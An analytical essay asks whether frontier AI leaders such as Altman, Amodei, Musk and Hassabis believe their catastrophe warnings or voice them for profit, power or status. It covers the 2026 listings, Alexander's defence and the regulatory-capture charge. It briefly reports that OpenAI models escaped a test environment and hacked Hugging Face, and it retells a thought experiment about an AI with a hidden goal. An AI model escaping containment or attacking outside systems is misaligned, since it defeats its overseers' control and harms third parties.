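# Do AI leaders say what they think? Power, status and legacy as motives in frontier AI development

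## The people, the companies and the question

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. Most of them openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and some aim to go further and build "superintelligence". Several of their leaders have said for years that this technology could end in catastrophe. They have also said that they build it for the good of humanity, and that the world is safer if careful people get there first. Critics, rivals and some former colleagues suspect that money, power, standing among peers or a place in history explains the leaders' choices better than their stated reasons do.

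### The leaders

Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and one of its founders. Greg Brockman, another founder, is its president. He took over the ChatGPT product business in July 2026 after the executive Fidji Simo left, according to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026). By December he oversaw an estimated more than half of OpenAI, according to a *Financial Times* profile cited in Lichtenberg's *OpenAI’s ‘leader in waiting’ Greg Brockman on going public* (2026). The profile also called him the most plausible successor to Altman. OpenAI has announced no succession.

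Ilya Sutskever, a third founder, was OpenAI's chief scientist and sat on the board that briefly dismissed Altman in 2023. He left in 2024 and now runs Safe Superintelligence, which set out to build a safe superintelligence and sell nothing until it had done so. The company had nonetheless raised $7 billion by August 2026, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). The chipmaker Nvidia had bought a large stake the month before, when *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company still had no product.

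Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it money early on, then left, started a competitor, xAI, and sued his former partners. He runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, which has since absorbed xAI and its chatbot Grok. Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI before he and a group of colleagues, including his sister Daniela, left and founded Anthropic. He is its chief executive, and its models are called Claude.

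Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, which Google later bought, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Much of the writing about him calls him the chief executive of Google DeepMind, but on 5 August 2026 he became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running the laboratory. Observers disagree about whether this was a step up or a step down, which makes it hard to say why he made the move. Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026) described Hassabis as "elevated", while Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026) put the change in the context of delayed models and a string of departures. Google's own announcement, which Hassabis co-signed with Alphabet's chief executive Sundar Pichai, was titled *The next chapter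 of our AI momentum* (2026).

Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive of Meta, is on the list because his company spends on the same scale and he controls a majority of its votes. He has talked about catastrophe less than the others, so the dispute over stated reasons applies less to him.

### How the companies came about

Most of these people have at some point founded, funded or left one another's companies.

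| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind in London. |
| 2014 | Google buys DeepMind. |
| 2015 | Altman, Musk, Brockman, Sutskever and others found OpenAI as a nonprofit. |
| 2018 | Musk leaves OpenAI's board. |
| 2019 | OpenAI sets up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control, with a cap on what investors can earn. |
| 2021 | The Amodeis and other former OpenAI staff found Anthropic. |
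| 2023 | Musk founds xAI. |
| 2024 | Sutskever leaves OpenAI and founds Safe Superintelligence. |
| 2025 | OpenAI turns its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a public purpose written into its charter. The nonprofit keeps formal control. |
| 2026 | SpaceX, now including xAI, lists on the stock market in June and Anthropic in November. OpenAI files its first papers for a listing. |

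The sums in the last row are very large. SpaceX sold shares at $135 each and raised a record of about $75 billion, at a valuation of just under $1.8 trillion (Popa, *SpaceX rings the bell on its record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Anthropic broke that record five months later by raising $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history*, 2026). Its shares were priced at $83 and opened at $111.50, and the market briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

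OpenAI has moved more slowly. O'Brien reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) that the company was worth $852 billion when it announced its confidential filing in June. OpenAI said then that a listing might "be a while" because some of its plans were easier to carry out as a private company. In December Brockman named 2027 as the most likely year for a listing.

As their companies moved to go public, both chief executives said the money would not change their principles. Altman published a long post alongside the June filing arguing that a handful of companies or governments should not control AI, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). On Anthropic's first day of trading, Amodei promised that neither business nor political pressure would set the pace of its work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO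 Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026).

Outsiders have few ways to check such statements, which is the main reason people care about the motives behind them. A few executives decide which models to train, how much testing is enough and when to release. They know things about unreleased systems that legislators, journalists and customers do not, and they ask for trust because of that knowledge. Their statements also seem at odds with their conduct. Umoh recounts in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (2026) that Amodei published an essay in September 2026 saying companies must slow their most powerful models so that safety work can catch up, though the limits he proposed depended on the whole industry joining in. Altman told an interviewer the same month that AI could escape human control, and he too favoured pacing its development. Constantin reports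 in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that at the end of November Altman and Brockman asked the leading laboratories to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become, with safeguards before each step up. All three men went on competing. If they mean what they say, the public is hearing a warning from the people best placed to give one; otherwise it may be hearing a sales pitch, or an attempt to write the rules that rivals will have to follow.

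### Three questions that people run together

Guesses about what drives these men are easy to find. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) condenses *The AGI Chronicles*, a book by the reporter Kevin Roose, into three short portraits. It portrays Amodei as a man who believes he is building something like the atomic bomb and has to finish before reckless people do. He used to give every new employee a history of the bomb, and he has likened himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, pressed for an American bomb and then fought to restrain its use. The article portrays Altman as a salesman who wants whatever is biggest and fastest, for a purpose VandeHei calls a mystery, and Hassabis as a scientist competing hard in a race he never wanted.

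The portraits are a columnist's digest of a reporter's reading, so they are weak evidence of what anyone thinks. They are a fair sample of how people discuss the subject, though, and the one of Amodei shows where the discussion tends to go wrong. Even if he does fear the reckless (VandeHei cannot tell whether that means China or Altman), that doesn't establish whether the fear is why he founded a company, or whether he would have founded it if the work had promised no fortune and no say over what happens next.

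A leader's public reason for an act raises three questions. Does the leader believe the stated reason? Is it why the leader acted? Would the leader have done the same thing if it had brought no money, power or praise?

An invented case shows how the answers can differ. Marta owns the only bridge-building firm in her valley. She tells the town council that the old bridge could collapse and the town needs a new one, and the council hires her firm to build it.

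In one version of the story, Marta has seen cracks in the piers and is afraid. But she saw them two years ago and said nothing until she ran out of orders. Although she believes her own warning, fear is not why she went to the council, since she had been afraid for two years without going.

In another version of the story, Marta goes to the council the same week she finds the cracks, and she goes because of them. She believes her warning, but preparing the case takes a month of unpaid work, and she would have stayed at home without some prospect of a contract. Few people would call her a hypocrite in this version. Plenty of doctors who care about their patients would not work for nothing either.

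In the last version, Marta thinks the old bridge will stand for another fifty years. She wants a new one because children walk to school across the old one, which has no footpath. She thinks the council will never pay for a footpath but will pay to prevent a disaster. She would build the new bridge at cost and let somebody else take the credit. She believes her own warning is false, but she has no selfish motive for giving it.

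None of this tells the council whether the bridge is safe. For that it has to send somebody to look at the piers.

### Motive, incentive, power, status and legacy

A motive is what moves a person to act, so that without it they would have acted differently. An incentive is a reward or penalty attached to a choice, whether or not it influences the person choosing. Any founder with shares in a company about to go public has an incentive to say things that raise the share price, but it takes separate evidence to show that they spoke for that reason. Commentators on AI leaders often establish an incentive and then write as if they had established a motive.

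Read strictly, the definition of motive fails when a person has two reasons to act and either would have been enough. Suppose that Marta fears a collapse and also needs the contract, and that either one would have sent her to the council. She would still have gone if one of them were removed, so the definition implies that neither was her motive, which cannot be right. One repair is to count each as a motive because it would have been enough without the other. This does not help an observer, who sees the same visit to the council either way and can learn more only from an occasion on which the fear and the contract favor opposite actions. The founders of AI companies are often in Marta's position, because building the most capable models, which they call good for humanity, also makes them rich and important.

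Power is the ability to decide outcomes, and in this field it mainly means a say in who controls advanced AI. Status is a person's standing among others, including rivals and peers, so it can't be held in secret as power can. Legacy is how later generations will remember them. The three often rise together, which is why people group them as "ego", but a leader can also give up one to gain another. Someone who hands control of a dangerous system to a public body loses power but may be better remembered for it. A researcher who publishes a celebrated result gains status without deciding anything.

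Fundraising is, on its own, weak evidence of an AI leader's motives, because a leader would have to raise money whether they cared only about humanity, about control or about winning. Frontier AI consumes capital at a rate that few industries have matched. Lichtenberg cited a report in *The Information* that OpenAI was on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, against the $25 billion it had planned in February. When Altman first raised the idea of a listing, he gave the need for vast amounts of capital as a reason. As for personal wealth, Musk's fortune stood at $782 billion on the eve of the SpaceX listing, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *SpaceX IPO set for liftoff in record market debut*. At that level a few billion more can hardly change how a person lives, and critics of very rich founders tend to cite power or fame as the motive instead.

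### Lying, selective emphasis and self-deception

A leader whose public reasons differ from their real ones has not necessarily lied. Lying means saying something one believes is false in order to make someone else believe it. Marta is lying if she expects the bridge to stand for fifty years.

Selective emphasis means choosing which true statements to make and which to leave out, so that the listener gets a lopsided picture. Marta does this if she photographs the worst pier and does not mention the three sound ones. Executives do it every day, and mild cases are not scandalous. On stage in December 2026, Brockman was asked about OpenAI's finances. Lichtenberg noted that Brockman did not address the cash burn and instead spoke of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. Brockman also put the yearly rate of the company's advertising sales at "$2 billion, $3 billion". Days earlier, OpenAI's finance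 chief, Sarah Friar, had arrived at $3 billion by multiplying the $8.2 million that advertisers spent on a single day by 365. The arithmetic is correct, but the day was Cyber Monday, one of the busiest shopping days of the year. The figure was flattering, but Friar kept it from being misleading by saying that she did not want to oversell it and that a steady rate at that level would take time.

In self-deception, by contrast, the speaker is sincere. Psychologists use the term motivated reasoning for reaching a conclusion because one wants it to be true, usually without noticing. If Marta has an empty order book, she might inspect the bridge, find the hairline cracks that every old bridge has, and come home frightened. A reporter who got hold of her diary would find nothing to expose, because it would match what she told the council. Her need for work had already biased her when she decided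 what the cracks meant.

Promises are the hardest statements to classify because a promise is neither true nor false when it is made. Suppose Anthropic's shareholders later press for a faster release and Amodei gives way, or rivals agree to the limits Altman and Brockman have called for and OpenAI then exceeds them. Any of the three men might have lied in November 2026. He might also have meant what he said and changed his mind when the promise became hard to keep, or sincerely but wrongly believed he would never give in. Outsiders would see the same broken promise in each case.

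## The view that AI leaders mean what they say

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), by the psychiatrist and widely read blogger Scott Alexander, defended the leaders of AI companies against the charge that they make up their warnings. It appeared in October, a few weeks after Amodei's essay on slowing down, when sceptics were explaining such talk as a way to lift share prices. Some thought the warnings were advertising, since software capable of killing everyone must also be capable of doing a firm's paperwork. Others thought the companies wanted to distract the press from plagiarism and water use. The most popular explanation was regulatory capture, in which frightened governments would let a few well-connected companies build AI and forbid everyone else from doing so.

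Alexander calls all of these stories false. He argues that experts outside the companies are as worried as those inside, that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that a plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb". The second argument is the strongest, although the documents behind it are milder than he makes them sound.

### Worried people outside the companies

Alexander's main evidence about outsiders is a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Alexander says most of them were academics with no company affiliation. Over half of the respondents put the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" at 10% or more, and about 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Alexander expects the numbers would be higher today.

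The survey question combines two outcomes, so a respondent who expects people to survive but permanently lose control of their future would give the same answer as one who expects everyone to die. Researchers also chose whether to reply, and Alexander does not report how many declined. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the survey overstates the share of AI researchers who are worried. Even then, roughly 800 published researchers gave the danger at least a one in ten chance, and it is hard to believe that they all did so to protect a company's share price. The survey gives less support to Alexander's stronger claim that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders, because the figures he quotes combine the two groups.

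Alexander also points to the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, for their work on deep learning. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn the public, and put the chance that AI would destroy humanity between 10% and 50%. Yoshua Bengio began campaigning the same year. The third, Yann LeCun, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. Alexander describes Hinton and Bengio as unaffiliated with any major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until he resigned. He belongs with the insiders who left, such as Paul Christiano, who quit OpenAI in 2021 to found a safety nonprofit and later spoke of a "50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level. Others gave up shares, or probably did, so they could speak.

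LeCun's calm about AI risk is hard to explain if AI executives talk of doom simply to raise money. But a company head can also have a commercial reason to play down danger, so his reassurances are no better proof of sincerity than Amodei's warnings.

Many informed people are frightened of AI without being paid to be, so it is believable that a given chief executive is frightened too. But this cannot show that Altman or Musk is. An executive who privately thought the danger was nonsense could still repeat warnings from Hinton and Bengio, and would find them more useful because respected scientists had made them.

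Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, agrees with Alexander that the alarm coming from AI laboratories is more than marketing. "These guys do believe what they are saying," he writes. But he adds that this is no reason for anyone else to believe them, since practically everyone in AI safety also belongs to the Rationalists, a community that grew up around a few blogs and forums. (Alexander is one of its best-known writers.) If Karpf is right, a thousand worried people may have picked up the worry from a few dozen, so their agreement is weaker evidence that AI is dangerous than a thousand independent judgments would be. This hardly affects the question of sincerity, because people who pick up a belief from their friends still hold it.

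Karpf's concession has some value as evidence because he has no wish to flatter the industry, though he was writing about laboratory insiders in general and not about any chief executive. In *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) goes further and takes the chief executives' professions of altruism as sincere, while granting that their selfish interests happen to favor the same behavior.

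### Amodei in 2013 and 2017

To learn about a particular leader, one has to look at what they said before they had anything to sell. Amodei's record starts on 27 October 2013, when he was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. He spent much of that day arguing about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that expected advanced AI to destroy humanity unless someone first worked out how to make it safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser spoke for the institute. Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, and Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, were on Amodei's side. MIRI (2014) edited and paraphrased the recording before publishing it, so the published wording is close to what people said but not exact.

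Alexander cites this conversation as the moment when Amodei began discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. He is right, but Amodei spent most of it arguing that MIRI was too gloomy. In the full transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Karnofsky says he called the meeting because he, Amodei and Steinhardt kept telling one another that MIRI's strategy was bad.

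Yudkowsky gave them an example. Programmers build an AI to make people happy and test it thousands of times by checking whether people smile. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by making people happy. Once it is powerful enough to manufacture smiling faces directly, it covers the universe with them. Smiles were its goal all along, but the programmers never knew. Amodei found this "a very strangely written AI". He said it would have needed a detailed model of what makes people happy to produce smiles in the first place, and it seemed odd to pair such a good model with such a brittle goal. According to the summary that all five participants approved, he and Steinhardt thought this class of failure implausible.

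Amodei had other grounds for optimism. He suggested that many of the AIs that might end the world would first get something wrong about how the world works, and so fail before they became a threat. He did not think it would be too hard to inspect the internal state of a system that only answered questions. He proposed keeping that state small and limiting how often the machine could take human reactions into account, so that it had less room to manipulate anyone. When Yudkowsky doubted that outsiders would ever take the problem seriously, Amodei replied that NASA took asteroids seriously and that the Pentagon's research agency had once withheld money from synthetic biology over safety concerns. He said that whether MIRI's problem deserved its own field was part of what they were there to debate.

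Amodei was not warning anybody, so none of this amounts to the "exact same warnings" that Alexander says the leaders were giving before they had companies. But the transcript does show that he thought a catastrophe possible, and worth a day of his time, eight years before he founded Anthropic. Marketing is an unlikely explanation, because he was then a biophysicist who had not yet joined the AI industry.

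By July 2017 Dario Amodei was working at OpenAI, then a nonprofit with about 55 staff. Wiblin (2017) interviewed him for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. Amodei said he saw no reason in principle why a sufficiently powerful and badly handled AGI could not destroy humanity. He disagreed with people at MIRI who thought this was the likely result, and called it a "tail risk", an unlikely outcome bad enough to plan for. He also worried that a disturbed individual, an organization or a state might misuse a safe AGI. He thought it perhaps more likely than not that how to make AI safe would become clear as AGI came closer. He compared his work to installing a fire alarm, which is sensible even if the smoke turns out to come from a barbecue.

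He had a little more to gain by then. Safety was his job, his team was himself and Christiano, with a third person about to start, and he was using the podcast to recruit. This gave him some reason to present safety as a serious problem that talented people could make progress on. According to *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), he had told a blogger a few weeks earlier that the most valuable safety research also helped solve present-day problems, which suited him to believe. But these are the ordinary interests of someone who likes his work, and a much more frightening account of the danger would have served them at least as well as the one he gave.

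### Altman, Musk and Legg

Altman was far gloomier. In 2015, while he was running the start-up investor Y Combinator, he posted two essays on his blog. The first, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more likely to happen but less likely to kill everyone. A machine pursuing some other goal might get rid of humans without hating them, much as people wash bacteria off their hands without ill will. He wrote that surviving the arrival of such a machine might not be possible. He called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to agree that it would be dangerous but dismiss it as impossible or very far off.

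In the other essay, which a LessWrong user later reposted in full as *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, Altman asked the United States and every other government to regulate AI. He wanted a new agency to look for signs of secret projects, and he wanted companies to show it periodically what their systems could do. He suggested that past a certain point the law could restrict development to computers with no network connection, require human approval for each round of self-improvement, and let outsiders review parts of the code. He also asked for generous research funding for groups that complied. He said he generally thought technology was over-regulated, so he was arguing against his own inclination. He granted that superhuman AI might solve many of humanity's problems, but he thought this was "not the default case".

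A reader who commented on the repost took the essays as honest because Altman had not yet acquired a financial or reputational stake in AGI. That is fair about money, but the gap was short. Within months of posting the essays, Altman was discussing a new laboratory with Musk in private emails that later came out in court, and he helped found OpenAI before the end of the year. A person about to start a laboratory might favor rules that, in Altman's words, would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". But the inspections and code reviews would have applied to his laboratory too, and he could have drawn attention to a new AI venture without telling readers that AI might be impossible to survive.

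At the end, Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts, including "Dario Amodei (especially Dario)". Karnofsky and Muehlhauser are also on the list, so three of the five people from the 2013 conversation saw the essays before the public did. Alexander rightly treats each leader's early statements as evidence about that leader, but Altman and Amodei knew each other and did not notice the danger independently.

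Musk's best-known early warnings date from 2014. In August he wrote on Twitter that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and in October he told an audience at MIT that it was probably the biggest threat to humanity's existence. He had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it, but his fortune came from cars and rockets, and he had no AI laboratory of his own to promote.

In a written interview in 2011, Shane Legg named AI as his number one risk for the century, slightly ahead of an engineered disease. His company, DeepMind, was already a year old, so the interview cannot show that he worried before he had a company. The idea that its field would decide the fate of humanity might even have helped DeepMind, which had no product and no customers to put off, and needed investors and researchers who believed that AGI was possible.

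### Would a plot make sense?

Finally, Alexander argues from common sense that such a plot would be foolish. A company that tells people its product may kill them invites legislators to ban it and gives good engineers a reason to work elsewhere. Cigarette makers, by contrast, spent decades denying that their product killed their customers.

This argument has some force, but much less than the early record has. Executives often adopt bad plans, so the fact that a plan is bad is weak evidence that nobody adopted it. It is also unclear whether the warnings have harmed the companies. Anthropic's record share sale came two months after Amodei called for a slowdown, and nobody can tell from the price whether investors bought because of what he said or in spite of it.

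### From worry to building

A dated diary entry would prove that Marta, the bridge builder, had not invented the cracks to win the contract, but it would not explain why she went to the council.

The early record shows that Amodei and Altman worried about the danger of AI before they had a product to sell, so they did not make it up as a sales pitch. But the fear that AI might kill everyone is not, on the face of it, a reason to build it. Yudkowsky, Bengio and Christiano share that fear, but Yudkowsky worked on theory at a nonprofit, Bengio campaigns, and Christiano left a frontier company. If people with the same fear make opposite choices, something besides the fear must explain why some of them build AI.

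AI leaders may have creditable motives other than fear. In 2017 Amodei told Wiblin that he first came to AI out of curiosity about how intelligence works, which had led him to study physics and then the brain. By the time he finished, building intelligence seemed a better way to understand it than "studying the messiness of the brain". He hoped that AI might end disease and even war, and he thought that working on it gave him "a huge amount of leverage", both to bring about the benefits and to reduce the danger. He also explained why people at OpenAI thought that building AI would help them make it safer. Useful safety work had to be done at the forefront of AI, they reasoned, and being there would give them a better chance of getting their safety measures into the system that matters.

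Amodei's mildness about the risk weakens Alexander's account of him but supports the case for his sincerity. Someone who thought that AI would probably go well, could cure diseases and carried a small risk that he knew how to reduce would have good reason to build it, while the same decision would be hard to explain in someone who thought it would probably kill everyone. Altman's position in 2015 is harder to reconcile with founding a laboratory that year. He had written that a good outcome was not the default and that survival might be impossible, and the remedy he proposed in public was regulation. To justify founding OpenAI, he needed a further belief, such as that somebody would build AI regardless and that his group would do it more carefully. Either fear or ambition could lead a person to believe that honestly, and the blog posts do not help to tell which motive he had.

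Worrying early about AI risk could also win someone standing among influential people, a benefit that had nothing to do with selling a product. In 2013, an intelligent contribution earned attention from people in the field such as Karnofsky, and two years later Amodei was reading drafts for one of the best-connected investors in Silicon Valley. Amodei told Wiblin that by 2017 OpenAI's main donors were Musk, Altman and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, all of them willing to pay for work on safe AI.

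That does not convincingly explain Amodei's behavior in 2013. He could have pleased MIRI's staff more easily by agreeing with them, but he spent the day telling them that their favorite example was implausible. (Arguing well also wins respect in a community that prizes argument, so this does not settle the question.) The circle was also much smaller than the machine-learning profession. Amodei told Wiblin that most researchers in the field thought AI safety was about machines rising up to attack their creators. A young scientist who wanted their respect had reason to keep quiet about extinction, and Amodei responded by writing about household robots and video games and leaving AGI out where he could.

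The early statements are least useful as evidence of what motivates the same people now. "Personally, I've no interest in getting rich from AGI," Amodei said in 2017, when he worked for a nonprofit. His reason was that AGI would change what money meant, which applies to wealth but not to power or reputation. He may have been entirely honest, but he gave up nothing by saying it, and he could not have known how he would feel as the head of one of the world's most valuable companies.

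His views on the speed of AI development have changed. In 2017 he said that he was not trying to slow AI progress and that his work might even speed it up a little. In 2026 he called on the whole industry to slow down. AI systems became far more capable in those years, which alone could lead a sincere person to change his mind. If his opinions merely followed his interests, one might have expected him to worry less as Anthropic grew richer, but in public he has worried more. That is some evidence of his sincerity, unless a slowdown would benefit the companies that are already ahead.

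## The view that their warnings serve their companies

An executive can believe a warning and still profit from giving it. According to the commercial interpretation, profit now explains AI leaders' warnings better than fear does, whatever they felt when they started. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that the founders of both companies feared what Google and Meta would do with AI and presented their own laboratories as uniquely trustworthy, but that the same market incentives then turned those laboratories into corporate giants protecting "future investor value".

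People who take this view disagree about how the companies profit from the warnings. Some think talk of danger advertises a powerful product, while others think talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI already does. Officials and investors mostly suspect regulatory capture, through strict rules that large companies can afford but that would drive out smaller rivals and open-weights models (models anyone can download and run).

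### The alarm of September 2026

OpenAI gave its warning slightly before Amodei did. On 9 September, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described the company's worry. Around then Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, resigned in a public post that called for a pause and accused both companies of racing. Days later Altman told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI was open to slowing down, perhaps together with other laboratories, according to *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (The News International, 2026).

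That weekend, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had become much better at building its successors since the summer. The second was that in July a group of OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of models could take over "the entire internet".

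He asked every frontier company to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic promised to do this immediately, whether or not others followed. He also asked companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

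Altman replied that Sunday, writing that the shift toward safety would have downsides but was worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). He repeated OpenAI's support for federal rules and asked Washington to help with international coordination. Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress. Later that month, OpenAI representatives told reporters that independent auditors should check the laboratories if the government would not regulate them.

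ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), a story from the Associated Press, linked the warnings to the approaching midterm elections and the companies' need for fresh capital before they listed on the stock market. The need for capital fits Anthropic well, since it was preparing to go public. It fits OpenAI less well because Altman had already told his staff that the company would not list in 2026. But OpenAI had also had a hacking scandal, which would be less embarrassing if people saw the problem as industry-wide. Both companies also employed people who might leave as Coxon had, and workers at leading AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown (CBS News, *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*).

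Anthropic replied to the Associated Press that it had called for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, noted that the company had recently paused the training of its most advanced models and said that safety "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves".

### Danger as advertising

Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that critics had long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or hyping its products as so good that they are bad. In June, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic published a blog post suggesting that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided the company's peers agreed and somebody could enforce the agreement.

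The investor Gavin Baker does not welcome the warnings, although people with money in AI should if the warnings help sell it. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that on a podcast in August Baker blamed Amodei for the public's low opinion of AI, which Baker said was feeding opposition to data centers and making business difficult. He asked Amodei for a more positive image. Amodei replied that the public did not trust AI companies and that "a glitzy marketing campaign" would not help. He thought it fairer to criticize the companies for not yet delivering the benefits they had promised.

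Share prices support the same conclusion. On the Monday after Amodei's essay, SoftBank, one of OpenAI's main investors, fell 13% in Tokyo, and the chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix each lost more than 4% in Seoul, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *奥特曼：控制AI开发不等于停止 美国竞争压力再大也不能鲁莽行事* (2026). Investors were probably reacting to the prospect of slower spending on chips, and perhaps to the news that OpenAI would not list that year, so the falls are weak evidence of how they view warnings about danger. They do suggest that calling for a slowdown is an expensive way to promote an AI company.

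Some of the warnings also make poor advertisements. In a January essay that Axios covered in *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei ranked AI companies themselves among the dangers, just after authoritarian governments. He admitted that this was "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to say, but wrote that such companies control large data centers and could influence many millions of users. In September he wrote that Anthropic had had incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, though less severe, and that it would be a mistake to treat the attack as one company's failure. He could have presented it as exactly that if he had wanted to sell Claude as the careful alternative to ChatGPT.

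A better version of the marketing argument is that the warnings advertise the companies' caution. The Associated Press reported that both companies saw Coxon's resignation as a chance to present themselves as careful market leaders. Customers and recruits who worry about AI may prefer the company that worries most. In his essay, Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as an attempt to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, and to "make safety something on which AI companies compete". If this works, the warnings are good for Anthropic's business, but Amodei has been open about that, and the strategy would work even better if the company really were careful.

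### Extinction as a distraction

Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team and now works with the Risk & Security Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press in September that the debate had returned to existential risk "while deprioritizing a number of other safety-critical risks that exist today". Her example was military AI, which armed forces already use to kill people. She thought Silicon Valley was more comfortable discussing unproven threats than data centers' effects on the environment, hacking by AI systems, mass surveillance or war.

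Amodei brings up most of those subjects, which an executive trying to distract the public from them would presumably avoid. One of his two reasons for slowing down was a hacking incident that had already happened. Three months earlier, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had written about surveillance and autonomous weapons, proposed wage insurance and other help for people who lose work to AI, and repeated Anthropic's pledge to cover the electricity price increases its data centers cause.

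Amodei does discuss present harms, but Shoker has a better argument in how he does so, because he tends to describe them as early signs of something larger. On weapons, he describes a fully automated drone army that "sounds like science fiction today", while her complaint is about weapons in use now. He also treats public hostility to data centers as largely "a symbol or outlet for broader economic anxieties about AI", but somebody living beside one would describe it differently.

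Part of Shoker's claim is about the warnings' effect on public debate, which could be real even if no executive intended it. Reporters who cover extinction have less time to cover military targeting. But frightening predictions might also make editors more interested in AI generally, including its existing harms. Someone would have to count the coverage to find out which effect is larger, and that still wouldn't show what the executives intended.

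### Rules that keep rivals out

The economist George Stigler proposed the theory of regulatory capture in 1971. Chicago Booth's *Capitalisn't* (2021) summarizes the theory as saying that regulators set up to keep an industry honest come to act for that industry at the expense of consumers. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) cites as a textbook case the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and approved no new major carriers in 40 years.

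Senior officials in the Trump administration have long made this charge. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser and a venture capitalist, spoke of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". When Baker appeared in August on the podcast that Sacks co-hosts, Sacks applied the charge to Amodei. He wrote afterwards that an agency for AI would create long queues of models waiting for approval and handicap the United States against China. Yann LeCun, who made the argument while he worked for Meta, is the theory's best-known advocate among executives.

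The charge also comes from the left. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei's concern is genuine but finds that all of his proposals would benefit Anthropic.

Alex Tabarrok, an economist who writes the blog Marginal Revolution with Tyler Cowen, disagreed that month in a post on regulatory capture, arguing that the standard model of it does not apply to the AI companies. Cowen agreed, and added that the companies' leaders care mainly about winning in the market and much less about controlling a regulator. An economist might take this view because the airlines had a powerful board to influence, whereas Amodei and Altman were asking for rules from a president who called the risks a "HOAX". The federal body that tests some of their models relies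 on companies to submit them voluntarily.

Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, was more critical of the companies. He argued that big business doesn't need to capture these regulations because it created them. This is a useful correction because a company that drafts a rule can build in an advantage before any regulator exists.

Either way, a company seeking an advantage should support rules that burden its rivals more than itself and oppose rules that burden it more than its rivals. The public positions of the two companies and their largest competitors provide a rough test of this.

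| Measure | What it involves | Who took which side |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | The first serious attempt at binding AI safety rules in the United States | Google, OpenAI and Meta fought it, and the governor vetoed it |
| SB 53 in California, RAISE in New York and SB 315 in Illinois (2025–26) | Developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents | Anthropic supported all three |
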